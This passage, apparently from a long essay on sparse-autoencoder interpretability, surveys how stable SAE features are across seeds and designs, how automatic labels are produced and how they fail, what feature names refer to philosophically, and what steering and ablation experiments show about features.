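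Hedging comes from the reconstruction term, so removing the sparsity penalty would not eliminate it. It is also hard to diagnose in a real network, because networks sometimes merge features that tend to occur together, and a blended latent would then be correct. Shi and colleagues point out that calling a blended latent an error requires evidence about how the model represents the features, which the reconstruction can't provide.

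### Dictionaries from different random starts

Dictionaries of different sizes could contain different features just because they have room for different numbers of them. A cleaner test keeps the network, data, dictionary size and training method fixed and changes only the seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from.

Early results suggested that separately trained dictionaries find similar features. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds and reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of seed. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in the first had a close match in the second.

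Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a much lower figure with larger dictionaries and a different design. They trained top-k SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two dictionaries one-to-one with the highest total similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings agreed and both similarities were at least 0.7. In Pythia, 42% of latents met this standard, compared with 30% in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

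The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained, and it appeared to level off above zero. With nine seeds, about 35% of an average dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with 87% accuracy. The latent it was paired with in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

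Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the test with 96 seeds, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. They mainly used top-k SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream, with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction whose similarity to its own was 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, and the average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs.

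| Study | Network | Latents | Rule for a match | Share recurring in another run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 3,072 | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | About 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3.1 8B | About 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |

These percentages measure slightly different things, and each depends on the threshold used. A similarity of 0.7 is far too high to be a coincidence, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions nearly always have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. But a threshold of 0.7 still allows two latents to each match a third while being at right angles to each other.

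The overlap between SAEs also depends on their design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on the same layer. With about 62 latents active on average, ReLU SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. But they reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for top-k SAEs. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between ReLU SAEs. In their experiments, overlap fell as they added latents or allowed more to be active, and rose with longer training.

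Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between dictionaries to the loss function, which has many local minima, so training from different starting points settles in different places. If this is the only cause, a better training method would restore agreement without any change in the network. But several dictionaries may be equally good, in which case no training method would help. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. More training therefore removes some of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it.

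### What the unstable latents are

The stable latents seem to matter more than the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstructions and put the results back into GPT-2. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

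Stable and unstable latents also have different automatic labels. Labels referred to substrings, such as word fragments, for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones, and to phrases for 4% of unstable latents and 32% of stable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from the label alone with 88% accuracy. A GPT-2 feature for a certain kind of phrase is therefore more likely to reappear in a retrained dictionary than a feature for a word fragment.

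The unstable latents rarely recur individually, but the region of activation space they occupy does, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 were confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the first 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Every run found the plane but divided it up differently.

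On this account, the repeatable thing is sometimes a subspace, and the latents are arbitrary axes within it. This would give a determinate answer, but to a different question from the one researchers usually ask. The account also has limits for GPT-2, because the researchers do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way, and the region that GPT-2's unstable latents share is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the full residual stream, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A region that large can hardly be a feature in the same sense as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

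### Assumptions about shape

Seed studies compare SAEs of the same design, so they can't reveal errors that every SAE of that design makes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design works well only if concepts have a certain geometry. It looks at a latent's receptive field, the set of activations for which the latent is active.

In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a latent's receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. (JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.) Such a latent can pick out a concept cleanly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. If a network uses small values along a direction for one concept and large values for another, no flat boundary can isolate the first concept, because any side that contains the small values and excludes zero also contains the large ones.

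A top-k SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input. Each latent's receptive field is a set of cones, so the SAE can separate concepts that differ in angle even where a flat boundary would fail. But k is the same for every input, which suits a network in which all concepts need the same number of dimensions. Real concepts probably need different numbers. For example, researchers have described truth as a single direction and days of the week as a circle in a plane.

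Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on real activations, and found that SAEs miss concepts that violate their assumptions. They also built SpaDE, a new design that allows for both complications, and it recovered concepts that the others had missed. They conclude that no single design will suit every network, so two designs can disagree about a network even when both have trained properly.

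Curved structures show the effect most clearly. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced points on a circle of radius one. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every point, and their values sum to 1.27 on average. Seven latents, one for each day, can also do this with suitable offsets, and their values sum to 1. The first dictionary captures the circle but has no latent for Tuesday, while the second has one but does not record that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

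Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied such structures, which mathematicians call manifolds. They found that real SAEs fall between the two extremes, with latents that cover overlapping stretches of the curve. They call this dilution. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, gives an example in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of a temperature curve, and another for extreme heat is active at the other.

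Both labels are accurate, but nothing about the temperature scale requires a boundary at any particular point. A second dictionary might divide the same curve elsewhere, and a comparison of latents would then count the two dictionaries as disagreeing. In line with this, Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues found only weak overall agreement between decoder directions, but stronger agreement within individual manifolds. Goodfire recovers whole curves by grouping latents that tend to be active together. A temperature feature found this way is a better candidate for a type than any single latent in the group.

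### Raising consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction and sparsity. To increase this agreement, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the ones most likely to reappear. They built a new SAE from these and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so good reconstruction does not seem to require the less stable latents. However, further training shifted some of the chosen latents towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions still had some use.

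Dictionaries can match more closely without being better evidence. An SAE whose directions were fixed in advance would be perfectly consistent across runs but reveal nothing about the network. Shi and colleagues describe a less obvious case. Archetypal SAEs had seemed unusually stable, but Brzozowski and Chung found that all the runs began from the same starting values, so the dictionaries were identical before training. With independent starting values, the design had no advantage in their tests. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Its developers told them that every SAE began from the same seed, which may explain some of the matches others have found between its layers.

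Tying the dictionary more closely to the network's behaviour does not guarantee agreement either. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output learned different features from different seeds, and that adding a requirement to match the activations made the features stable across seeds.

### Theorems that guarantee recovery

Mathematicians have proved that some methods recover the true features under certain assumptions. Joshi and colleagues cite earlier proofs that some assumptions are necessary, because without additional structure, nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled observations alone.

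One kind of theorem makes assumptions about the activations. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that a variant of the SAE recovers the features if a particular statistical model generated the activations. But Cui and colleagues worked out the best possible SAE solutions in certain settings and found that these solutions match the true features only when the features are extremely sparse. In the four-object example, two properties are present in every activation, and the best solution misses both. To apply a theorem that guarantees recovery to a language model, a researcher would have to show that the model's activations meet the theorem's conditions, or come close enough, and finding features with recognisable labels does not show this.

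Other theorems assume better access to the system. Liu proved that one can recover the directions inside a certain class of functions by choosing the inputs and observing the outputs, even when there are more directions than dimensions. Ordinary SAE training does not allow this choice of inputs, because it uses whatever activations the researchers happened to collect.

Joshi and colleagues describe sparse shift autoencoders, which use pairs of inputs that differ in a few unknown respects. The method looks for directions that explain the differences sparsely, and it provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to permutation and scaling. In the four-object case, changing a blue square to a red square moves the activation by (−2, 0), which takes one step along the colour axis but two along the diagonals. If most pairs differ in one property, the method will learn colour and shape, whereas an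 ordinary SAE learned objects. It can't separate colour and shape if they always change together, a point Joshi and colleagues also make about sentiment and topic.

The guarantee holds only for whatever varies within the pairs. Someone who chooses pairs that differ only in colour has already decided that colour is a candidate feature. The guarantee also does not establish whether later layers use colour separately from shape.

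### Similar features in different models

Features that recur across separately trained networks would be harder to explain as an accident of one SAE. Comparing features directly across networks is difficult because the residual stream has no privileged basis. McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested how much this matters using nine copies of Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters), each trained from a different seed.

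In most layers, an SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than always predicting the average activation would. McCann then found the single rotation that best aligned the two copies' activations on the same texts. After that rotation, the original SAE accounted for 85–99% of the variance without retraining. The rotations looked random, as one would expect if training favours no particular orientation.

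This suggests that the copies arrange their activations in much the same way and differ mainly in orientation, but it is weaker evidence that they have the same features. When McCann gave the SAE random noise with the same average and the same correlations between dimensions as the real activations, the SAE still reconstructed 94–98% of the variance. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore require only that the two sets of activations have the same overall shape. To show that the features match, one would have to check that the same latents respond to the same texts in both copies.

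McCann also reports similarities of about 0.9 between the decoder directions of different copies before any rotation. This is puzzling because, if the copies differ by a random rotation, their directions should hardly match in 512 dimensions, even after a nearest-neighbour search. Shared starting values for the SAEs could produce such a match, which is another reason to treat high similarities between dictionaries with care.

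### Recurrence and shared bias

Latents that recur in nearly every run are not products of chance, but they could still be products of the method. In the four-object example, the dictionary of objects has the lowest loss, so every successful run would find the same four latents, even in the network that works only with colours and shapes. Training with different seeds cannot rule this out, because the SAEs share a loss function, a design and a set of texts.

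However, when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so stable latents also reflect something that training put into the activations. By contrast, good labels alone do not show that an SAE has recovered learned features, as Heap et al. (2026) warn in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Stability still does not show whether the network uses the structure that training produced in the units that the SAE reports or in other units that would reconstruct it equally well.

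One response is to identify the feature with what all the equivalent dictionaries have in common, roughly as structuralist philosophers would recommend. Another is to look for evidence that rules out some of those dictionaries. Agreement between designs with different assumptions about geometry would be stronger evidence than agreement between random seeds, because different designs are less likely to produce the same error. Evidence about later layers would be stronger still. In the four-object example, changing a red square's colour coordinate and watching the later neurons would distinguish the two networks, which training more SAEs on the activations would never do.

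## How features are named and what the names refer to

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents per layer, far more than people can inspect, so researchers leave most of the labelling to language models. Neuronpedia, a public website, shows latents from open models with their labels and strongest activations.

### How automatic labelling works

Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they keep the texts with the highest values and highlight the tokens where it is active. A language model called the explainer reads these texts and writes a label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the explainer gets ten texts and is told to say what concept or pattern the latent detects in one or two sentences, or in at most ten words in another version.

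The last step is to score the label on new texts. A second model, the judge, reads each text with the label and predicts whether the latent is active. In detection scoring, the score measures how often the predictions are right. When OpenAI researchers introduced automatic labelling for neurons, they instead had the judge predict activation values and correlated those with the real ones.

A label's score depends on much more than the latent it describes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that pipeline choices dominate the variance in scores. To isolate the explainer's influence, one of its experiments gives two explainers the same texts and keeps the judge fixed. Another scores each label alongside three paraphrases. All four wordings would score the same if the score reflected only how well the described concept fits the latent.

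Relying on the texts that activate a latent most strongly also hides how it behaves on other texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found that a latent labelled as mentions of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. The explainer can also misread the strongest texts themselves. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, one automatic label refers to physical actions involving force or effort, but the philosopher Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked at the top texts and found verbs applied to body parts, as in "eyes fluttered shut".

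### Baptism and description

A latent now has two names, an index (such as latent 30028 in layer 29) and a label (for this latent, "references to coffee").

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that ordinary names refer through a kind of baptism. Parents name a child, other people pick up the name from them, and it still refers to that person even if most of what people believe about the person is false. A description such as "the tallest person in the room" instead refers to whoever fits it, and refers to no one if two people tie.

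An index refers to a latent by assignment, like a proper name, rather than by description. If the label "coffee" is wrong for latent 30028, "latent 30028" still refers to the same encoder and decoder weights. But those weights belong to one dictionary, so the index can name a type only in the trivial sense that any encoder defines one, and it can't be used to say that two networks share a feature.

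A label such as "references to coffee" can apply to many networks, as a name for a type should. But the label only states a condition, and a given network might contain no features that meet it, one, or many.

Kripke's account of words for natural kinds suggests how researchers could name a type by pointing to particular activations. People could name gold by pointing at samples and meaning whatever kind of stuff the samples were, long before anyone knew its atomic number. A researcher could likewise point to ten strong activations and use "the coffee feature" for whatever internal kind they belong to. The name could then refer to a type even if the label described it badly.

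Naming a feature by pointing at samples works only if the samples have one relevant kind in common. Ten texts containing the word "coffee" share a topic, but they also share the letters c-o-f-f, and pointing at the texts doesn't show which one is meant. Philosophers call this the qua problem, because the person naming the sample has to name it *as* something. If the network groups the activations in one way, that grouping could determine what the name refers to. Otherwise, the researcher's choice of words determines it.

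### One label for many latents

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often labels fail to identify a single latent. The study used 722 latents from the models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project on circuits. The experts used only 235 different labels. Of the latents, 129 had a unique label, while 82.1% shared theirs with at least one other latent and 40.3% with at least nine. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 latents in 18 places across the two models.

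McCann also expresses the problem in bits. Picking one latent out of 722 takes log₂ 722 = 9.50 bits of information. If *n* latents share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ *n* bits to find the right one. For "plural nouns" that is 6.66 bits, so the label supplies only 2.84. The average number of missing bits, where *N* is the number of latents and $n_a$ is the number with label *a*, is

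$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a = 2.85 .$$

The labels therefore supply 6.65 of the 9.50 bits, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits of uncertainty are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely latents.

Several latents can reasonably share a label, since a name for a type ought to apply to many things. A network that tracks plural nouns through several layers could well have a latent for them in each. McCann accepts that some of the repetition may reflect the model. But the experts' notes show that the 101 latents differ. Some respond in algebra or scientific writing, some respond in several languages, and others make the words "are" and "were" more likely.

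The figures also depend on the sample. Most of the common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the latents sampled are hardly typical. McCann expects latents to share machine-written labels even more often, but these labels tend to be longer, which could make exact duplicates rarer. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports over 150 latents in Llama 3.1 with "coffee" in their labels, most of which differ slightly.

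Differences in wording between the labels were a poor guide to differences between the latents. The researchers took five coffee latents from one layer and chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for cafés and coffee culture, and "Pinot Noir" for drinks, particularly wine and coffee. The latent with the matching label was the one that responded most strongly to the terms in only two of the five cases. Identical labels were no more reliable. Three latents in different layers were all labelled "references to coffee", but they responded differently to the same text.

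### Why detection scores miss the problem

In detection scoring, the judge considers one latent at a time, and the score depends only on the latent's label and the texts on which it is active. Two latents with the same label that are active on the same texts must therefore get the same score. McCann proves this and expects a similar result for latents that are active on similar texts.

The scores can also be equally high for latents that behave differently. Suppose latent A responds to plural nouns in algebra and latent B to plural nouns in recipes. The test for each latent uses ten texts that activate it and ten that don't, and one of the second ten contains a plural noun. A good judge given the label "plural nouns" gets 19 out of 20 right for each latent. The label scores highly for both, although it doesn't show how they differ.

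McCann proposes discrimination scoring to detect this. For each latent A, the researcher finds its neighbours, the latents active on the most similar sets of texts. The judge then sees pairs of texts, one that activates A but not a given neighbour and one that activates that neighbour but not A. A's label passes if the judge, using it, rates the first text as more likely to activate A. "Plural nouns" would score about 50% because it fits the algebra and the recipe equally well, while "plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 100%.

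With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score, and McCann has not yet tried it on real labels. It also cannot distinguish two latents that are active on exactly the same texts, because there are no pairs to show the judge. Such latents could be distinguished only by their effects. Another proposal, which takes less compute, divides the detection score by the number of latents that share the label, but that would penalise even a perfect name for a type that occurs in many layers.

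### Labels in other languages

If a label describes a meaning, the latent should respond to that meaning however it is expressed. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A program can convert one script into the other without changing the words. Karne used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, and recorded which latents of Gemma-3-27B were active at the end of each sentence.

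The latents responded to meaning to some extent. Although an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase differ in script and wording, an average of 39% of the latents active on either were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences.

Karne then selected latents that had labels about meaning, such as "Olympic athletes", and were active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. The table shows how often these latents were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

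| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Because Karne chose latents that were already active in English and Russian, the table may exaggerate the gap between those languages and Serbian. It does not exaggerate the gap between Serbian's two scripts, which meaning cannot explain. Karne suggests that this gap arises because Serbian Cyrillic is probably the rarest of the four forms in the training data. Even so, the latents mostly followed the content, since they were inactive on unrelated sentences 77–96% of the time.

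Some of these misses were on sentences that did not contain the labelled concept, so the latent did not fail to detect it. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and judged that 92% of the labels at least partly fitted the texts that activated the latent most strongly. But the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a latent labelled "historical events" was active on three of four versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in a medical centre, and inactive on the one in Serbian Cyrillic. If the label is right, the latent should have been inactive on all four, and its activity on the other three needs explaining.

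The gap between the scripts was nearly the same with two explainers, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and Karne takes this to suggest that the problem is in the latents. However, both explainers worked from the texts that activated the latents most strongly, so they could easily make the same mistake.

### Words mistaken for concepts

The latent labelled "references to coffee" in layer 29 responds to the token "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" where it would have written "coffin", so the latent's effects also matched the token. They found a similar latent labelled "Morocco" that responds to "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly for drinks such as wine and coffee, is inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such errors are.

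Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for the same kind of error more systematically. Earlier researchers had compared texts that reason step by step with ordinary texts, and called the latents that differed most "reasoning features". But reasoning texts also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". Ma and colleagues therefore counted a latent as a reasoning feature only if it was active mainly on reasoning, did not respond to ordinary text that merely contained typical reasoning phrases, and stayed active when someone reworded the reasoning.

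They selected the 100 latents that best separated the two kinds of text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent. This significantly increased the activation of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations they report in most detail, the effect was large for 23–66% of the latents.

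For latents that passed this test, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each one responded to and tried to write counterexamples. These had to include ordinary texts that raised the latent above 50% of its highest value on reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning that left it below 5% of that value. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as genuine. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

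Ma and colleagues also explain why SAE training might favor such cues. Suppose reasoning texts always contribute 1 along a direction for "wait", while the rest of the reasoning varies from text to text and contributes a vector of the same length spread over 1,600 other directions, about 0.025 along each. If the directions are all orthogonal and the sparsity penalty λ is 0.1, the best code reduces every value by 0.05 and sets smaller ones to zero. The cue keeps 0.95 of its value, while about 95% of the other values become zero. Real training is more complicated, but the example shows how a sparse dictionary can keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning.

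The results count against the label "reasoning" for these latents, but as Ma and colleagues point out, the models might still represent reasoning across many latents. The counterexample test is also very strict. A determined search might find exceptions even for a latent with a simple meaning, so it would help to run the same test on the Golden Gate Bridge latent.

### What has the name: vehicle or content?

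The word "feature" adds to the confusion about names because it is used in two senses. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher of cognitive science, collects examples from two influential interpretability papers. In some passages, features are parts of the network, such as curve detectors connected by weights, while in others they are things the network detects, such as a cat's whiskers. Like Williams and colleagues, the essay recommends separating vehicle (how a network represents something) from content (what it represents).

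An index names a vehicle (the thing that represents), and a label like "coffee" names a content (what it represents). The phrase "the coffee feature" mixes the two, which makes some disagreements look deeper than they are. For example, the 101 "plural nouns" latents could be 101 vehicles with the same content. They would then form a single type by content, but perhaps not by vehicle.

The distinction also affects what counts as an error. If latent 30028 represents coffee, it misrepresents coffins, but if it represents the token "coff", it makes no mistake about "coffee" or "coffin". The texts on which it is active aren't enough to tell which it represents, because an unreliable coffee detector and an accurate token detector would be active on the same texts. The latent's effect on the word "coffin" is evidence that it represents the token, because it shows that the rest of the network also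 uses the latent as information about the letters.

### The regress argument

Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether a feature can have content by itself. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, challenges the view that a complete list of directions, each with one simple meaning, would fully describe a network.

Features can't be the whole explanation of how a network understands concepts. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how activating that feature produces understanding. Either the explanation relies on another feature, and the same question arises again, or understanding can come from something other than a feature for the concept. Smith's example is chess. A player might have an internal picture of the board, but choosing a move on it is nearly the same problem as choosing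 one on the real board. At some point, some machinery must produce legal moves without consulting a stored rule. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls this tacit representation.

The label "Arabic feature" doesn't explain how a network recognises Arabic. The feature might respond only to Arabic letters, or also to grammar. Smith concludes that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. A variable that counts how often a procedure has run, for example, has an important use but matches nothing in the text, so an explainer would struggle to name it from the texts that activate it most strongly.

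In a later review of the essay, Smith judged that the regress was probably always fatal to versions of the view in which each direction has a single meaning. Smith remained sceptical of a version in which directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but thought it seemed more defensible.

One reply is that representing something does not require understanding it. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents temperature because of what makes it rise and how people use the reading, and the thermometer does not need another thermometer inside it. A latent could represent Arabic because of its own causes and effects. Accepting this reply stops the regress, but it also means accepting much of Smith's point. If the content depends on how the latent connects to the rest of the network, the same direction in a network with different connections could represent something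 else or nothing.

A reader of the essay raised the further difficulty that current techniques may be unable to distinguish a network with no such features from one whose features humans cannot interpret. Smith replied that they could in principle, because a structure that has a clear function but does not break down into directions would be evidence against the strong view.

### A holist reading

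Meaning holists think a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Grindrod has defended this view as an interpretation of how language models represent words, since words with similar meanings lie close together in the models' vector spaces. SAEs suggest a rival view, on which "king" may get its meaning from a combination of basic features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*.

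Grindrod argues that an SAE can rebuild an activation by adding up latents even if the latents aren't parts of the activation's meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, many strips would be interchangeable. You could rebuild the words from a stock of these strips, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings. The latents' readable labels are better evidence for the rival view that latents are units of meaning, but Grindrod finds that the labels rarely look like basic parts. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B includes labels for roofing materials, sports injuries and pilot credentials.

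Grindrod treats latents, like words, as items in a network of similarities, so a latent's meaning depends on what lies near it. This view fits the finding that the residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the space leaves the distances between items unchanged.

On the holist reading, features are again defined circularly by other features, and enlarging the dictionary would give every latent new neighbours. Words could provide fixed points, because two networks can share the word "salt" whatever their dictionaries contain. *VASAE* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses words in this way. It adds a term to the SAE's loss that pulls each decoder direction towards the nearest token embedding, the vector with which the network first represents a token, and names the latent after that token. In GPT-2 small, about 90% of the latents in all but the last layer had a similarity of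 at least 0.8 to a token embedding, and reconstruction was about as good as for a standard SAE.

This gives each latent a name without an explainer. But the training objective pulls the latents towards tokens, so a match between a latent and a token is weak evidence that the network uses those units. Zhang and colleagues describe the names as geometric identifiers. In the last layer they examined in Llama 3.1 8B, few latents lay close to any token.

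Grindrod raises a different difficulty for holism, that features may not be countable. Between any two directions there is a third, so a network of features might need infinitely many nodes. Grindrod replies that we shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, or between Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, so the meaningful directions are probably separate points. This seems right for people and household objects but is less convincing for temperature, since the halfway point between cold and hot is also a temperature. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", are continuous.

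### Whether a bad label counts against the feature

A simple way to find out whether the label or the latent is at fault is to write a better label and test it on new texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples. Neuronpedia had labelled one latent as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. In both cases the old label was wrong, and the latent was at least consistent enough for a different description to predict its activity.

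The "coff" latent can also be kept under a new label. The network may well have a type for that token, but the latent is no longer evidence of a type for coffee, which was the claim people cared about. Similarly, a "reasoning" latent that responds to "Let's break down" can be relabeled, but it then loses the link to reasoning that was the reason for choosing it.

A failure to find a good label is harder to interpret. The latent may be a mixture with no unity, or it may do a definite job for which English has no short phrase, as Smith's counter does. A long list of exceptions suggests a mixture if the list grows with every new set of texts, as a description of "grue" things would. The exceptions matter less if the description is awkward but precise and keeps making correct predictions.

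A good label is weak evidence by itself that a latent marks a real regularity in the activations, because annotators also found patterns in the texts that most strongly activated random directions in BERT. The evidence is much stronger if the label also predicts the latent's activity in new languages and distinguishes it from its neighbours. Even then, the label describes when the latent is active, and the network might not use the latent.

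## What intervention experiments show about features

To find out whether a network uses a latent, researchers change the latent's value during a run and see how the output changes. These experiments are the best evidence that a feature affects the network's computation and is not just a pattern in its activations. But each edit changes particular activations, so it is unclear how much it can show about the feature as a type.

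### Ablation, steering and interchange

In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output, or the part of an activation along one direction, with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice, but some components never output zero in ordinary use, so researchers often use the average over many inputs or the value from a randomly chosen input. If the network's output changes, the network was probably relying on something in what was replaced.

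Steering adds a direction *d* to the activations, at one text position or at many:

$$h' = h + \alpha d .$$

The researcher can set the strength α to any value. Templeton and colleagues, for example, fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

An interchange intervention takes the new value from another run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation from that run and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. The researcher can also exchange only the part along a direction *v* of length one. If the activations in the two runs have readings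 $p_A$ and $p_B$ along *v*, the edited activation in run B is

$$h_B' = h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v .$$

The reading along *v* is then one the network produced itself, so it lies within the natural range, but the whole vector $h_B'$ may be one that no text would produce.

Much current work relies on strong steering. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how the open model Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character and the roles it plays. For each latent, they added or subtracted twice its peak activation at every token and generated 72 texts. A language model described the effect, and the researchers used that description to label the latent. Some latents made a character break off and comment as an AI assistant. Such labels describe what a latent does, not just when it is active. But adding twice the peak takes the latent well beyond any value in the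 data, and subtracting it corresponds to a negative value, which an SAE latent can't have.

### Hacking's argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that successful manipulation is the best reason to believe in things we cannot see. According to a review of his book in the London Review of Books, he came to this view after a friend told him that physicists were changing the electric charge on a tiny niobium ball by spraying it with positrons or electrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". In *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1997), first published in 1982, he calls such entities "tools, instruments not for thinking but for doing".

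Miller, in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?*, finds five ways to read the argument. On one of them, physicists' success in using electrons to study other things would be a miracle if there were no electrons. A similar argument for steered features would need four premises:

1. Researchers use the feature as a tool to produce effects in something else.
2. They know some simple facts about what it does, which Hacking calls home truths.
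3. Their success would be very hard to explain if the network had no such feature.
4. The successful edits all involve the same kind of thing.

Steering only partly satisfies the first premise. It produces effects, and Danilov and colleagues use it to study something else, the model's characters. But the researcher adds the steering vector, whereas the electrons existed before anyone sprayed them. Researchers can add any vector, so adding one does not show that the network was already using it. Ablation and interchange fit the premise better because they work on values that the network computed.

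The second premise is only roughly true. An electron has the same charge and mass in every apparatus, but what we know about a steered latent is more like "adding this direction makes the model talk about bridges", which may not hold in other settings. Danilov and colleagues left out a late layer of Gemma because steering there had little effect, and Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that steering vectors behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

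The third premise is doubtful for strong steering. A large enough push might affect later layers in ways that ordinary activity along the direction never does. The output would then change as expected even if the network did not normally use the direction for that purpose. This matters for Hacking's argument, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, attacks the fourth premise. An experimenter manipulates individual things, but the claim that electrons are real is about a kind. Gelfert quotes Reiner and Pierson's point that an experiment alone does not show whether one kind is at work "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds". One could try to name the kind by its effects, as whatever the experimenter is manipulating, but Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments From Experimental Practice*,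 notes that this still requires some minimal description of the thing. Naming a coffee feature by pointing at texts raised the same problem.

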